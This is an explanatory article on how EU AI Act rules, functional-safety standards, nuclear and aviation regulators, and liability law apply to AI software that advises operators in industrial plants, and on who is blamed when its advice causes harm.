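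In the water sector, the Commission lists software that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as high-risk. Software that recommends aeration settings at a sewage works, like the system in Hiroshima, would probably not be high-risk unless a mistake could endanger people.

### What the Act requires, and when

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its life, but sets no percentage. The vendor must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use, and Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the vendor defined beforehand. This should prevent a vendor from choosing the target after seeing the result, but the vendor could still set an easy target or choose a metric that hides rare failures. For critical infrastructure, the vendor assesses its own compliance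 without an outside body.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires vendors to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and, where appropriate, stop the system. Vendors must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the plant to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A plant that punishes operators for refusing recommendations would have trouble meeting these requirements. But neither article explicitly requires anyone to measure how many wrong recommendations the overseers catch, so a vendor could provide a clear display, a training course and an override button without knowing whether operators catch 20% of errors or 80%.

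These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other listed areas, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are regulated products or safety components of such products. For machinery, the Commission must instead add the AI requirements to the machinery regulation itself, in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028.

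Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. A vendor that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may matter to municipal waterworks. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining on new plant data is a significant design change. The answer could determine whether the Act's high-risk duties ever apply to a model that a company retrains every few weeks.

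Even for advisory systems outside the high-risk class, vendors and plants must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use the systems. Since July 2026 the Act has made clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. A training session on the system's known mistakes would be a good way to comply, and far more useful to an operator than a general course on AI.

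### Functional-safety standards

Functional-safety standards cover equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm, such as automatic shutdown systems. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and IEC 61511 applies it to the process industries. Neither covers the quality of advice, so a vendor cannot use them to certify that a recommended set point is good. They are still useful for designing the protection around an advisory system.

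IEC 61511 requires engineers to consider how the ordinary control system could cause an accident. Unless that system meets the standard, they must assume that it fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The standard has no equivalent figure for advice to operators, but a plant could apply the same principle by including harmful recommendations in its hazard study and assuming they are no rarer than the evidence shows.

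TR 5469 addresses AI more directly and classifies its uses by their relation to the safety function. One category covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by triggering it more often. Another covers AI that is separated from the safety function in a way that prevents it from affecting the function. Advice on set points will often belong in the first category, because an operator who follows a bad recommendation may push the process closer to tripping an interlock.

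Bad advice can make accidents much more frequent even if the interlock is as reliable as before. If an interlock has to act once every ten years and fails one time in a hundred, an accident will occur about once every 1,000 years on average. If bad advice adds one demand on the interlock every two years, the total rises to 0.6 demands a year, and accidents become six times as frequent, at about one every 167 years.

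TS 22440 is meant to provide requirements, whereas TR 5469 only describes methods. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project notice for Part 1 of TS 22440, describes that part as a companion to existing functional-safety standards. Part 1 may suit advisory systems slightly better than TR 5469 because it refers to conventional safety functions that protect "a system using AI technology", which could include software that only advises. TR 5469 covers those that protect "AI controlled equipment". However, the TS 22440 series is still mainly for people who build safety-related systems, according to the British standards body BSI.

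Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* contains examples. Its latest published stage is the close of comments on the committee draft on 11 April 2026. Until the series is finished, a buyer who wants evidence about an AI system's advice has to put the tests and acceptance thresholds in the contract.

### Nuclear power and aviation

Both industries grade AI partly by how much it leaves to people. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan has four levels of AI use. AI assists human decisions at level 1, augments them at level 2, makes decisions under human supervision at level 3, and makes them without human intervention at level 4. The regulator expects that higher levels may need greater scrutiny. In 2024, it and its British and Canadian counterparts published principles that also take into account the consequences of a failure.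 These matter because a level 1 tool that helps diagnose a reactor fault can do more harm than a level 3 tool that adjusts the office ventilation.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes finer distinctions in its 2024 concept paper. AI at level 1A helps people take in information, and at level 1B it helps them decide. At level 2A it carries out actions that the user directs, and at level 2B it decides and acts under supervision. A dashboard that recommends a temperature would be level 1B. Adding an "accept" button that sends the value to the control system would probably make it level 2A, although both designs count as advisory in a process plant.

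Both regulators also expect evidence of how people and equipment perform together, though this comes from older rules on human factors, not from the AI levels. When the American nuclear regulator reviews a new control room, its staff look for an "integrated system validation", in which crews work through normal and emergency scenarios on a realistic simulator and testers compare the results with criteria set beforehand. EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes require manufacturers to show that trained crews can use cockpit equipment safely and manage their own errors. Evaluations with pilots in a simulator or in flight are a normal way to show this.

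These requirements don't automatically apply to every small advisory tool, such as a maintenance assistant, and they don't set a minimum share of wrong recommendations that people must catch. But the nuclear method already tests crews in difficult scenarios against fixed criteria, so a refinery could adapt it by adding wrong advice to some of the scenarios.

### Who answers for a harmful recommendation

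Suppose a fuel depot's software recommends pumping for three more hours because a level gauge has stuck. The operator clicks "accept", the tank overflows, and the fuel catches fire and burns a contractor. The company that runs the depot, the software vendor and the operator may each be held responsible.

The company that runs a hazardous site has the broadest duty. The EU's Seveso Directive requires it to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents. The directive calls this company the "operator", which can be confused with the human operators who use the AI. The company keeps this duty even when it buys the software from a vendor. It chooses the software, maintains the gauges and decides how many people are on shift.

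The vendor may owe compensation. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The contractor could claim for the burns if the software was defective, and the vendor could not reduce the payment by arguing that the operator should have noticed the mistake. If the operator was also burned, a court could reduce the operator's compensation for contributing to the accident. The depot could not use the directive to claim for its tank, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. Whether the depot could recover that loss would depend on the contract and national law.

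A plant can also take over the vendor's duties under the AI Act. If it turns a general chatbot into a safety component, and the new use is high-risk, the plant becomes the "provider" and must meet the requirements itself. Under the amended Act, the original vendor must then help, for instance by disclosing the system's known limitations and the ways it fails. But the Act exempts vendors who have clearly specified that nobody may change their system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the plant responsible for meeting the requirements without the information it needs to do so. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend agreeing on responsibilities beforehand, in contracts that describe the AI's functions and define each party's role. They also want vendors who discover that the AI can give improper advice to notify plants.

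### Blame and the nearest human

The operator has the least control over the software but is the easiest person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that in an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

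One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but the control panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. They received much of the blame for an error that the control room's design had made likely.

Advisory software could make this worse because it records the operator's actions in detail, and investigators who start from the log will find the operator's mistake first. At the depot, the log would include the recommendation, the click and the time between them, but not the fact that the gauge had no backup or that the operator had 60 recommendations to review that shift.

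Operators can still bear some responsibility under Elish's argument. For example, it would be fair to put some of the blame on an operator who had been trained to stop the pump when an independent high-level alarm sounded, but silenced the alarm to finish early. Blame should depend on whether the operator had the information, time and authority to act differently.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. Such policies can then do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and by shifting responsibility from the institution to the person overseeing it. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the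 justification.

Public review is harder to arrange for a private refinery's steam settings, but the requirement for evidence applies directly and would fill the main gap in Article 14 of the AI Act. A vendor who relies on human oversight to reduce a risk would have to show how often representative operators catch the errors that create it, and a plant would have to show the same for its own crews.

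There is still a good case for keeping one accountable person. When a vendor, an integrator, a data team and a shift crew all contribute to a decision, each can blame the others, and nobody may feel responsible for stopping a dangerous operation. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Naming one person gives the crew someone to call and inspectors someone to question. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly write that "humans are responsible for functional safety".

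This person does not have to be the shift operator, and it makes more sense to name a manager who can refuse to introduce the software, pay for another sensor, reduce the number of recommendations and withdraw the system after a bad test. Operators would still have to follow their training and report doubts. At the depot, the operator could only accept or reject the recommendation to keep pumping, but the manager could have installed a second gauge before the software gave any advice.
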